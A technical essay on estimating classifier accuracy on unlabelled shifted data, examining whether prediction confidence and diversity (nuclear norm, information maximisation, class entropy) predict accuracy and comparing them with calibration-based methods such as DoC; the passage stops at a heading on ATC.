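# Whether prediction diversity and confidence together predict classifier accuracy under dataset shift

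## Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for an X-ray. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which are the correct answers. Researchers usually hold some labelled examples back from training and count the classifier's errors on them. Unsupervised accuracy estimation means estimating a classifier's accuracy on a new dataset that has no labels. The task is also called out-of-distribution performance prediction or automatic model evaluation.

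*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a practitioner who wants to run an X-ray classifier on images from a new hospital. Measuring the classifier's accuracy there would require paying radiologists to label the images. Reusing the old accuracy figure is not safe, because accuracy can fall even when the new data closely resembles the old. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions, but models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Moving to a hospital with a different scanner is probably a bigger change than rebuilding the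 test set was.

### How data change

The source data are the labelled examples on which developers trained and validated the classifier. The target data are the new, unlabelled examples it must classify. Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target distributions.

Under covariate shift, the distribution P(x) of inputs x changes, but the probability P(y | x) of each label y given an input stays the same. Under label shift, the class proportions P(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives both definitions and notes that most existing work concerns one or the other. At the new hospital, a scanner that produces darker images causes a covariate shift. A winter in which pneumonia doubles causes a label shift, because more patients are ill but infected lungs look the same. The textbook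 *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. A real hospital could have both shifts at once.

Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Suppose the images stay the same but the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that P(y | x) changes (researchers call this concept shift). The classifier's accuracy falls, but its outputs are the same as before, so they can't reveal the drop. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists an unchanged P(y | x) as the common assumption of performance estimation methods, and notes that researchers have mostly studied the problem under strong assumptions about where the change originates. Work on the measures discussed here usually also assumes a closed-set setting, in which the target data contain exactly the same classes as the source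 data.

### The prediction matrix

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the k logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_l}}$$

For example, with two classes, logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. The prediction matrix contains these probabilities for the whole target set, with one row per example and one column per class.

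Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, proposed reading two properties off this matrix. Confidence is how certain the individual rows are. The simplest measure is the average of each row's largest probability. Another uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k classes are equally likely, so a confident row has low entropy. Diversity, which the paper calls "dispersity", is how evenly the predictions across the whole table are spread among the classes. It can be measured by averaging all the rows and taking the entropy of the result. In their first experiment, Deng, Suh and colleagues instead counted how many images the classifier assigned to each class and took the entropy of the counts.

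Three small matrices illustrate the difference. Each covers four images and two classes, with two images truly belonging to each class.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

| Matrix | Average confidence | Average prediction | Entropy of the average prediction (natural log) | Accuracy |
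|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0%, 50% or 100% |
| B | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 50% |
| C | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 50% on average, by guessing |

Average confidence is 0.9 for both A and B, so it cannot separate them, even though B puts every image in the first class and must be wrong on half of them, while A may be right on all four. Diversity separates A from B but not from C, which gives every class the same probability on every image. Only A has both high confidence and high diversity. This is the reason to use a joint measure, a single score that depends on both, such as the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

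The example favors A because the true labels split evenly. If all four images belonged to the first class, B would be perfect and A would be right only half the time. A model that swapped the two classes would also produce A, but its accuracy would be zero. Using diversity as a sign of accuracy therefore relies on assumptions about how models tend to fail and what the target data contain.

None of this would be necessary if models were calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p is correct. Its average confidence over the whole dataset then equals its accuracy, as Guillory and colleagues point out. The model in Matrix B is far from calibrated, with 90% confidence and 50% accuracy. Modern networks are often miscalibrated even on familiar data, and calibrating them on source data does not reliably fix their confidence on target data. Li,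 Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, still start from the premise that confidence stops being a reliable guide to accuracy under shift.

### Two kinds of test

Researchers check a score by applying it to labeled datasets and hiding the labels from the method. They can do this in two ways, which *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls dataset-centric and model-centric evaluation. In plainer terms, these are the fixed-model test and the model-ranking test.

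A fixed-model test applies one model to many datasets, and the score should rise and fall with that model's accuracy. A company faces this situation when it decides at which hospitals its X-ray classifier is safe to use. A model-ranking test applies many models to one dataset, and the score should rank them by accuracy. A single hospital needs this ranking when it chooses among a dozen off-the-shelf classifiers.

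A score can track one classifier's accuracy across datasets but fail to rank different classifiers on the same dataset. Suppose model X is right on 70% of images at one hospital and 60% at a second, with average confidence of 0.95 and 0.85. Model Y is right on 75% and 65%, with average confidence of 0.80 and 0.70. For each model, confidence and accuracy both fall by 10 percentage points between hospitals. But at either hospital, the model with higher confidence is the less accurate one. This happens because X's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 points and Y's by only 5, a difference that matters only when the two models are compared with each other.

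A measure can also do well in a model-ranking test but fail in a fixed-model test. Recht and colleagues found that the order of models by accuracy was almost exactly the same on their rebuilt test set as on the original, so source accuracy alone would rank models very well on that dataset. But it can't predict how a fixed model's accuracy changes across target datasets, because the model's source accuracy is the same for all of them.

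### Correlations and percentages

Most studies report one or both of two statistics. Spearman's ρ compares rankings. Rank the n datasets (or models) by score, rank them again by true accuracy, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of item i. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the score swaps one neighbouring pair among four models, the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

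R², the coefficient of determination, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in accuracy a straight line through the scores explains. A high R² requires the points to lie close to a line, not just to be in the right order. In both of their papers, Deng and co-workers first stretch the axes near 0 and 1, so a high R² there means the points lie close to a straight line on the stretched scale.

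R² and ρ can disagree badly. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten methods on 29 target datasets, shows a score with an R² of 0.881 and a ρ of -0.911. The points lie close to a line, but the line slopes the wrong way, and R² doesn't indicate direction. In another plot, a few very inaccurate models raise R² to 0.912 while ρ is only 0.475. A third score follows a curve and has a ρ of 0.793 but an R² of 0.475. Yu, Li and colleagues prefer ρ for these reasons. That seems right for choosing a model, but someone who needs an accuracy figure should also consider the fit.

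Average confidence can rank datasets well for a fixed model but rank models poorly on a fixed dataset. Deng, Suh and colleagues used it to order 95 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and got an average ρ of 0.989 over three networks. Deng, Tu and colleagues used it to order 65 networks on one heavily noised version of CIFAR-10 and got a ρ of 0.049, no better than a random order. That was its worst result in their ranking tests (it reached 0.833 on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set), but the fixed-model result gave no reason to expect it.

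Even if the nuclear norm correlates perfectly with accuracy, a score of 0.8 does not mean that the model is right 80% of the time. Converting the score to a percentage requires fitting a line on labelled datasets. These can be made without new labelling by corrupting copies of labelled source images, since a blurred image of a cat still shows a cat. The line is then fitted to the score and true accuracy on each corrupted copy of the dataset. If a model scores 0.9 where its accuracy is 80% and 0.7 where it is 50%, the line gives an estimate of 65% for an unlabelled dataset with a score of 0.8. Each model needs its own line, but ranking does not require one because it uses only the order of the scores.

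A line fitted on synthetic shifts may not hold for natural ones, which is the weak point of this approach. Guillory and colleagues tested this by fitting lines on synthetic shifts and applying them to natural ones. Common statistical distances between source and target data helped predict accuracy under other synthetic shifts but failed under natural ones, where average confidence without a fitted line did better.

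Some methods estimate accuracy directly, without fitting a line. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces ATC, which estimates accuracy as the share of target examples whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data. DoC, from Guillory and colleagues, subtracts the fall in average confidence from source accuracy. Mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, is the natural measure for these methods, and Li and colleagues use it. Unlike ρ and R², it penalizes an estimate that is 20 points too high on every dataset, which would still correlate perfectly with accuracy.

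### The datasets that recur

Most experiments start from models trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, or on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The target datasets have either synthetic shifts, which a program creates by altering existing images, or natural shifts, which come from the way people collected the data. Yu and colleagues found that most methods rank models well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

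- ImageNet-C is a set of damaged copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities, and supplied four extra kinds. Studies that use all 19 therefore have 95 test sets, each with the same even class mix as the original.
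- CIFAR-10-C applies the same recipe to the CIFAR-10 test images.
- ImageNet-V2 is the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, in three versions of 10,000 new photographs.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, among them cartoons, origami, tattoos and embroidery.
- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints chosen at random. Only 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet, and on those Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, measured a performance drop of 40 to 45%.
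- CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Researchers corrupt its test images in the style of ImageNet-C or swap in paintings of the same birds. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some images also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained there may already have seen part of the test.
- WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, assembled by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*. Two of them recur:
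  - Camelyon17 asks whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, with separate hospitals for training and testing, and the two classes are equally common.
  - iWildCam asks which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from an automatic camera. The test cameras are new, and light, background and the relative numbers of each animal all differ from camera to camera, so the inputs and the class proportions shift together. Because rare species matter most to ecologists, the benchmark replaces accuracy with macro F1, an average over species that gives a rare animal as much weight as a common one.

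## The view that confidence and diversity are both needed

Deng and colleagues argued in 2023 that a good classifier should give "predictions with high confidence and high dispersity", and that a score based on confidence alone will misjudge some datasets. In 2025 Deng and colleagues extended the argument from tests of a fixed model to tests that rank models. They claim that classifiers fail in a particular way under shift, and they chose the nuclear norm as the score that should detect this failure.

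### Why predictions might crowd into a few classes

Before a neural network computes its logits, it turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Training moves the features of images from the same class close together and pushes different classes apart. The last layer draws boundaries between the groups. According to Deng and colleagues, shift often makes the features of new images bunch into a few clusters. The last layer then assigns most of the images to a few classes. Thick fog, for instance, might give photographs of very different objects similar features, and the network would then give most of them the same few labels.

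Confidence does not necessarily fall when this happens. A cluster can be far from every decision boundary, where the network's confidence is very high, and still contain many images that belong to other classes. Matrix B, which has the same average confidence as matrix A, is a small example.

If the true classes are equally common, crowding also forces errors. Let πⱼ be the share of images that the model assigns to class j. Only a share 1/k of the images truly belongs to that class, so no more than that can be correct there, and

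$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} \min\left(\pi_j, \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

A model that predicts only 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is therefore at most 60% accurate on a balanced dataset. This is probably the best argument for looking at diversity, but it sets only an upper limit on accuracy. Perfectly even predictions can have any accuracy, as Matrix A showed, so diversity must be combined with another signal, and Deng and colleagues use confidence.

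They first tested diversity by itself, measured as the entropy of the predicted-class counts. They ran four ImageNet models (ViT, BEiT, DenseNet and a large ResNet) on the corrupted datasets of ImageNet-C. For all four models, this entropy correlated with accuracy, with a Spearman's ρ above 0.95. When a model did badly on a dataset, it had usually put too many images into too few classes.

ImageNet-C suits this test very well because its classes are balanced, so any unevenness in the predictions must come from errors. The result also doesn't show that diversity adds anything to confidence. In the same paper, average confidence had a ρ of at least 0.98 for each of these four models. Stronger corruption lowers accuracy, confidence and diversity together, so each can correlate with the other two.

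Other researchers have found the same skew. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. CLIP predicts some classes too often on corrupted images, even when the test set is balanced, because the image features drift towards the text features of those classes. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues describe a similar skew in medical images, which they call prediction bias, in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026). *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) compares 16 versions of a dataset and finds that predicted classes are fairly even where accuracy is high and heavily skewed where it is low. But the model kept updating itself on the test images, so the updates may have caused some of the skew.

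A classifier's features also provide evidence. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) grouped the features of unlabelled images by predicted class and measured how far the centre of each group lay from the centre of all the features. This distance explained most of the variation in accuracy on corrupted images, with an R² of 0.972 on CIFAR-10-C. The tightness of each group did not reflect accuracy. Both findings fit the idea that groups move towards one another as a classifier fails.

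### Is the collapse confident?

In a rival account, shifted inputs make networks unsure. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that a network's outputs drift towards a constant prediction as its inputs become less familiar. This constant is the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the class proportions in the training data, so if the training data is balanced, every class gets the same probability. This drift ends at Matrix C, where average confidence would be low enough to give clear warning of poor accuracy.

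To test the idea, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to tell each new dataset from the training data, and measured shift by how well it succeeded. They then measured the distance between the classifier's predictions and the constant guess. Across eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-R, the distance generally shrank as the shift grew. Their explanation is that unfamiliar images match the network's learned weights poorly, so their features shrink from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms mostly determine the output. The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

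The two accounts can be reconciled because skewed class counts can occur with either a confident collapse like Matrix B or a drift towards uncertainty. For example, a model that outputs (0.52, 0.48) for every image is close to the constant guess and very unsure, yet it assigns every image to the first class, so the entropy of its class counts is zero. The first experiment of Deng and colleagues can't distinguish the two cases, and average confidence detects the drift but not the collapse.

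The difference also affects how one should measure diversity. In the 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues replaced the class counts with class entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction:

$$\text{class entropy} = H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here pᵢ is row i of the prediction matrix and n is the number of images. The model that always outputs (0.52, 0.48) has a class entropy of 0.692, just below the maximum of 0.693, although it predicts only one class. As a network becomes less certain, its accuracy falls but its class entropy can rise.

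This may explain an odd result on the CUB-200 bird dataset. For a ResNet-50 tested on corrupted versions of the dataset, the R² between class entropy and accuracy was only 0.458. Another diversity measure in the same paper, which compares the counts of predicted classes with an even split, reached 0.967. Deng and colleagues do not explain the gap, but we would expect one if many predictions had become unsure. On CIFAR-10 the two measures were much closer, averaging 0.951 and 0.965 respectively.

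### Two scores that combine the properties

Class entropy is high for Matrix C, so it needs a partner that penalises unsure rows. The information maximisation score (IM) supplies one by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$IM = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

IM reaches its maximum, log k, when every row is certain and each class is predicted equally often. It is zero when all the rows are identical, because the average row then has the same entropy as each row. IM can also be read as mutual information, which is how much knowing the input image reduces uncertainty about the model's prediction.

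The nuclear norm, written ‖P‖\*, takes a geometric route. Treat each row of the prediction matrix P as an arrow in a space with one axis per class. Find the direction along which the arrows extend furthest in total, by adding up the squares of their lengths along it. The square root of that total is the first singular value. Then do the same among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Arrows that all point the same way have one non-zero singular value, while arrows that point in many directions have several. The nuclear norm is the sum of all of them. Deng and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value:

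$$\text{normalised nuclear norm} = \frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

The division keeps the score from growing just because a dataset is larger. R² stayed above 0.96 for the three models tested on random subsets containing 20 to 90% of the images in each ImageNet-C dataset.

Each of the four rows in matrix A has a component of 1/√2 along the diagonal, the direction in which both classes count equally. The squares of these components add up to 2, so the first singular value is √2, or 1.414. Each row also has a component of 0.8/√2 at right angles to the diagonal, on one side or the other. Those squares add up to 1.28, so the second singular value is 1.131. The two singular values add up to 2.546, and dividing by the largest possible sum, √8 = 2.828, gives a score of 0.90. In B and C, all the rows point the same way, so each matrix has only one non-zero singular value.

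| Matrix | Average confidence | Class entropy (nats) | IM (nats) | Singular values | Normalised nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident and even | 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.37 | 1.414, 1.131 | 0.90 |
| B: confident, one class | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 1.811, 0 | 0.64 |
| C: unsure on every image | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.414, 0 | 0.50 |

(Nats are the units of entropy with natural logarithms.)

Both scores rank A first. IM is zero for both B and C, while the nuclear norm ranks B above C because B's rows are more confident.

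On a balanced dataset, the tie is the better answer. A model that gives every image the same prediction is right on 1/k of them, however sure it is, so B's extra confidence doesn't make it more accurate. Real prediction matrices never have identical rows, so this case alone is no reason to prefer IM. But it shows that the nuclear norm can rise with confidence even when confidence carries no information about accuracy.

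### What the nuclear norm measures

Some simple cases make the score easier to interpret. Suppose first that every prediction is fully certain, so each row has a single 1 and the rest zeros. Rows for different classes are then at right angles, and a class with nⱼ predictions has a singular value of √nⱼ. With at least as many images as classes, the normalised score is

$$\frac{\sum_{j}\sqrt{n_j}}{\sqrt{kn}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{\pi_j}$$

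Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Equity of Nuclear Norm Maximization in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derived the sum of square roots while studying the nuclear norm in its original role, as a quantity to maximise during training. They compared three matrices, each with four fully certain rows and two classes. The classes receive 4 and 0 images in the first matrix, 3 and 1 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third. The normalised scores are 0.71, 0.97 and 1.00.

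The 3–1 and 2–2 splits use the same number of classes but have different scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects how balanced the predicted classes are, which they call equity, more than how many classes appear. This corrects the explanation Deng and colleagues gave in the 2023 paper, that a larger nuclear norm implies that the model predicts more classes. With three classes, a model that divides its predictions evenly between two of them scores 0.82, while a model that uses all three but puts 98% of its predictions in one class and 1% in each of the others scores 0.69.

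The square roots also make an empty class lower the score much more than an underused one. Moving one image into the empty class raises the score from 0.71 to 0.97, and moving another raises it by only 0.03. If a model divides its predictions evenly among m of the k classes, its score is √(m/k). Using 250 of 1,000 classes therefore gives 0.5, although accuracy on a balanced dataset can't exceed 25%.

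A model with the lowest possible confidence gives every class a probability of 1/k on every image. Its score is 1/k, which is also the accuracy of guessing on a balanced dataset. For ImageNet, that is 0.001. A model that predicts the same class with full confidence on every image has the same accuracy, but its score is 1/√k, or about 0.032.

The most revealing case has perfectly even predictions. Take two classes, give half the rows the probabilities (c, 1 − c) and the other half (1 − c, c), with c at least 0.5. The singular values are √(n/2) and √(n/2)·(2c − 1). Their sum is √(n/2)·2c, and dividing by √(2n) leaves

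$$\text{normalised nuclear norm} = c$$

The nuclear norm score equals the average confidence, for any number of classes, if the predictions are spread evenly across the classes and each row divides its remaining probability equally among the other classes. In these cases the score adds no information beyond average confidence, and if the model is overconfident, the score is too high by the same amount. A model with 90% confidence scores 0.90 whether its accuracy is 90% or 60%.

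A weaker form of the result holds when confidence varies from row to row. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) shows that ‖P‖\* is the largest value of the sum of PᵢⱼYᵢⱼ over all matrices Y whose biggest singular value is at most 1. One candidate Y has √(k/n) at the predicted class of each row and zeros elsewhere. If the model assigns the same number of images to every class, this Y meets the condition and the sum equals √(kn) times the average confidence. The normalised nuclear norm is then at least as high as the average confidence. It can lower a score when predictions crowd into a few classes, but it cannot discount confident errors that are spread across all the classes.

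ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds and angles, seems to be a real example. In the appendix to their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues report that models often misclassify its images confidently, which gives a high nuclear norm, and they suggest this is why ObjectNet lies off the line that fits the corrupted datasets. Their explanation describes the failure that the algebra predicts. In the main text, however, they show ObjectNet very close to the line for one model, ConvNeXt, and count it as a success, so the size of the error may depend on the model.

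In the 2023 experiments, Deng and colleagues divided all logits by a "temperature" of 0.4 before applying softmax, because this improved the results of every method they compared. Dividing by a number below 1 sharpens the predictions, so a row of (0.9, 0.1) becomes about (0.996, 0.004), and (0.8, 0.2) becomes about (0.97, 0.03). Rows like these are nearly certain, so the score comes close to the formula with the square roots of the class shares. The nuclear norm in those experiments therefore probably measured diversity more, and confidence less, than its definition suggests. Correlations were stable for temperatures between 0.2 and 0.45, and the nuclear norm outperformed the other methods across the temperatures they tried.

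### Does a higher nuclear norm mean higher confidence?

Deng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the nuclear norm should capture both properties. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in a matrix:

$$\lVert P\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}^2}$$

A fully certain row adds 1 to the sum inside the root, and a completely unsure row adds only 1/k, so the Frobenius norm is a reasonable measure of confidence. With d as the smaller of n and k, the two norms satisfy

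$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\lVert P\rVert_* \le \lVert P\rVert_F \le \lVert P\rVert_* \le \sqrt d\,\lVert P\rVert_F$$

From this the 2023 paper concludes that a larger nuclear norm implies a larger Frobenius norm, and hence higher confidence.

A larger nuclear norm does not guarantee a larger Frobenius norm, because the inequalities only confine the Frobenius norm to a range, and the ranges for two matrices can overlap. For example, a Matrix D with two rows of (0.8, 0.2) and two of (0.2, 0.8) has a nuclear norm of 2.26 before normalisation, against 1.81 for B. Under the inequalities, D's Frobenius norm can lie between 1.60 and 2.26, and B's between 1.28 and 1.81. The actual values are 1.65 for D and 1.81 for B. D therefore has the larger nuclear norm (0.80 against 0.64 after normalisation) but the smaller Frobenius norm and the lower average confidence.

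The inequalities are even weaker with more classes. For ImageNet, √d is about 31.6, so they guarantee that the matrix with the larger nuclear norm also has the larger Frobenius norm only if its nuclear norm is more than 31.6 times the other's. Nuclear norms will rarely differ by that much between two datasets that a practitioner would struggle to tell apart.

The argument comes from Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, who worded it more carefully. They wrote that the Frobenius norm "tends to be larger" as the nuclear norm grows. Their own two-row example shows why "tends" is the right word. For rows (x, 1 − x) and (y, 1 − y),

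$$\lVert P\rVert_*^2 = \underbrace{x^2+(1-x)^2+y^2+(1-y)^2}_{\lVert P\rVert_F^2} + 2\,|x-y|$$

The first term is the squared Frobenius norm, which depends on confidence. The second term depends on how much the two rows differ. If both rows are (0.9, 0.1), the terms are 1.64 and 0. If the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the terms are 1.36 and 1.20. The nuclear norm is larger in the second case because the increase from having different rows is greater than the decrease from lower confidence.

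For a matrix of any size, the normalised score splits exactly into two factors:

$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{dn}} = \underbrace{\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt d\,\lVert P\rVert_F}}_{\text{spread}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\lVert P\rVert_F}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{certainty}}$$

Neither factor can exceed 1. Certainty reaches 1 when every row is fully certain. Spread reaches 1 when all d singular values are equal.

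| Matrix | Spread | Certainty | Normalised nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident and even | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| B: confident, one class | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| C: unsure on every image | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| D: less confident, even | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The spread factor differs from class entropy. C has the highest possible class entropy but the lowest possible spread, because its rows are all alike. This difference helps the nuclear norm, since both factors fall when a model drifts towards the same unsure prediction on every image, while its class entropy stays high.

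Part of the original argument holds, because a nuclear norm near the top of the scale does require both spread and certainty. Neither factor exceeds 1, so each must be at least as large as their product. A score of 0.90 therefore means that both are at least 0.90. Lower on the scale, a rise from 0.64 to 0.80 could come from more spread, more certainty, or a gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other.

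The link between the nuclear norm and diversity needs a similar correction. The 2023 paper justifies it with rank, the number of non-zero singular values, and cites a theorem that the nuclear norm is the best convex approximation to rank "within the unit ball". Recht, Fazel and Parrilo state the result for matrices with norm below one. Prediction matrices usually have larger norms (the largest singular value of B is 1.81), so Cui and colleagues rescale the norm before applying it. They also point out that rank approximates the number of predicted classes only when the predictions are nearly certain. For example, a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) has rank 2, although both rows predict the first class.

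If there are at least as many images as classes, a normalised score of s does guarantee that the prediction matrix has rank at least s²k, where k is the number of classes. For a model with a score of 0.5 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rank must be 250 or more, so its predictions can't all be combinations of a handful of patterns.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the two norms in an experiment that starts with a 4,096 × 64 matrix whose entries are all equal, then changes the entries over 100 steps to increase one norm or the other. Increasing the Frobenius norm left the effective rank, a measure of how many singular values matter, at 1, while increasing the nuclear norm raised it, in one setting to the maximum of 64. The matrix did not contain class probabilities, but the result also supports the reading that spread can increase the nuclear norm in a way that the Frobenius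 norm doesn't reflect.

Whether the trade between confidence and diversity is a good one depends on how each relates to accuracy. Preferring D to B makes sense on a balanced dataset, because B is at most 50% accurate while D could be right on every image. But the nuclear norm can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a model makes every prediction with full confidence on a large, balanced dataset with two classes, and puts three quarters of the images in the first class. It scores 0.97, although its accuracy can't exceed 75%. A second model on the same data has the pattern of D and is well calibrated, so it is 80% accurate and scores 0.80. IM and average confidence also rank the two models in the wrong order. Class entropy ranks them correctly, because it doesn't measure how certain the individual predictions are.

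## The view that confidence alone is enough if anchored to labelled data

Average confidence overestimates accuracy for Matrix B only because the model is miscalibrated. If nine in ten images belonged to the first class, a model that gave every image a 0.9 probability of belonging to it would be 90% accurate, and predicting the same class every time would not indicate a problem. On this view, the remedy for overconfidence is to measure it on labelled data and correct it. Good confidence scores would make a second signal such as diversity, which requires a guess about the class mix, unnecessary.

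### Why a calibrated model needs no second signal

Let S be the confidence of a prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is calibrated on the target data, then P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every level of confidence s. Averaging over the target data gives

$$E[S] = E\big[P(C=1\mid S)\big] = P(C=1) = \text{accuracy}$$

This derivation does not involve the classes, so it holds for any class mix and any spread of predictions. In *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) prove that a calibrated model's average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimate of its accuracy, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples and converges on the true value as the sample grows. The estimate's variance is at most 1/(4n) for n images, so with 500 images its standard deviation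 is at most about 2.2 percentage points.

Average confidence can also match accuracy when the model is not calibrated, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. In one test by Kivimäki and colleagues, a simple classifier called naïve Bayes had a calibration error of 21.4 points. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. The classifier's average confidence still differed from its accuracy by only 2.1 points.

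### How shift breaks calibration

A model can be calibrated on source data and overconfident on target data even if P(y | x) never changes. Suppose an X-ray classifier has confidence 0.9 on every scan but is right on 98% of sharp scans and 58% of dark ones. If 80% of the source scans are sharp and the rest are dark, its accuracy there is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so it is calibrated. At a hospital where half the scans are dark, its accuracy is 78%, but its confidence is still 0.9.

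*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a classifier to stay calibrated under covariate shift. The expected accuracy at each level of confidence must stay the same, though the inputs may change a great deal. The X-ray classifier fails this condition because it gives sharp and dark scans the same confidence.

Kivimäki and colleagues produced an extreme failure with simulated data. They trained a logistic regression, whose decision boundary is always straight, on two classes separated by a circular boundary, then calibrated it on 25,000 further examples. Its calibration error was 0.1% on data like the training data, but rose to 27.2% when they increased the share of hard examples from 20% to 60%. Average confidence then differed from accuracy by 26.8 points.

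### DoC: subtracting the source gap

As a formula, DoC's estimate of accuracy on the target data is

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T = \text{acc}_S - \left(\overline{\text{conf}}_S - \overline{\text{conf}}_T\right)$$

If a model is 80% accurate on source data with an average confidence of 0.90, and its confidence falls to 0.82 on target data, DoC estimates an accuracy of 72%. It assumes that the model is as overconfident on the target data as on the source data, in this case by 10 points. DoC also corrects the ranking of models X and Y from the opening example, because it removes each model's overconfidence. It correctly estimates accuracies of 60% for X and 65% for Y at the second hospital.

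Let g_S be average confidence minus accuracy on the source data, and g_T the same gap on the target data. As estimates of target accuracy, average confidence is off by |g_T| and DoC by |g_T − g_S|. DoC is therefore better when the two gaps have the same sign and the source gap is less than twice the target gap in size. This means DoC can be better even when the gap shrinks, although Kivimäki and colleagues say it must then be worse. For example, if overconfidence falls from 10 points on the source data to 8 on the target data, DoC is off by 2 points and average confidence by 8.

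Guillory and colleagues tested average confidence and difference of confidences (DoC) in 2021 on 12 ImageNet models and six natural shifts. Assuming that accuracy stayed the same gave a mean absolute error of 23 points. Average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points and DoC to 7.2. A version of DoC with a line fitted on synthetic shifts reduced it to 5.0. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that other researchers chose because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong, the fitted version was still off by 38.9 points. Methods based on confidence have the most difficulty with confident errors like these.

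### ATC: counting the confident predictions

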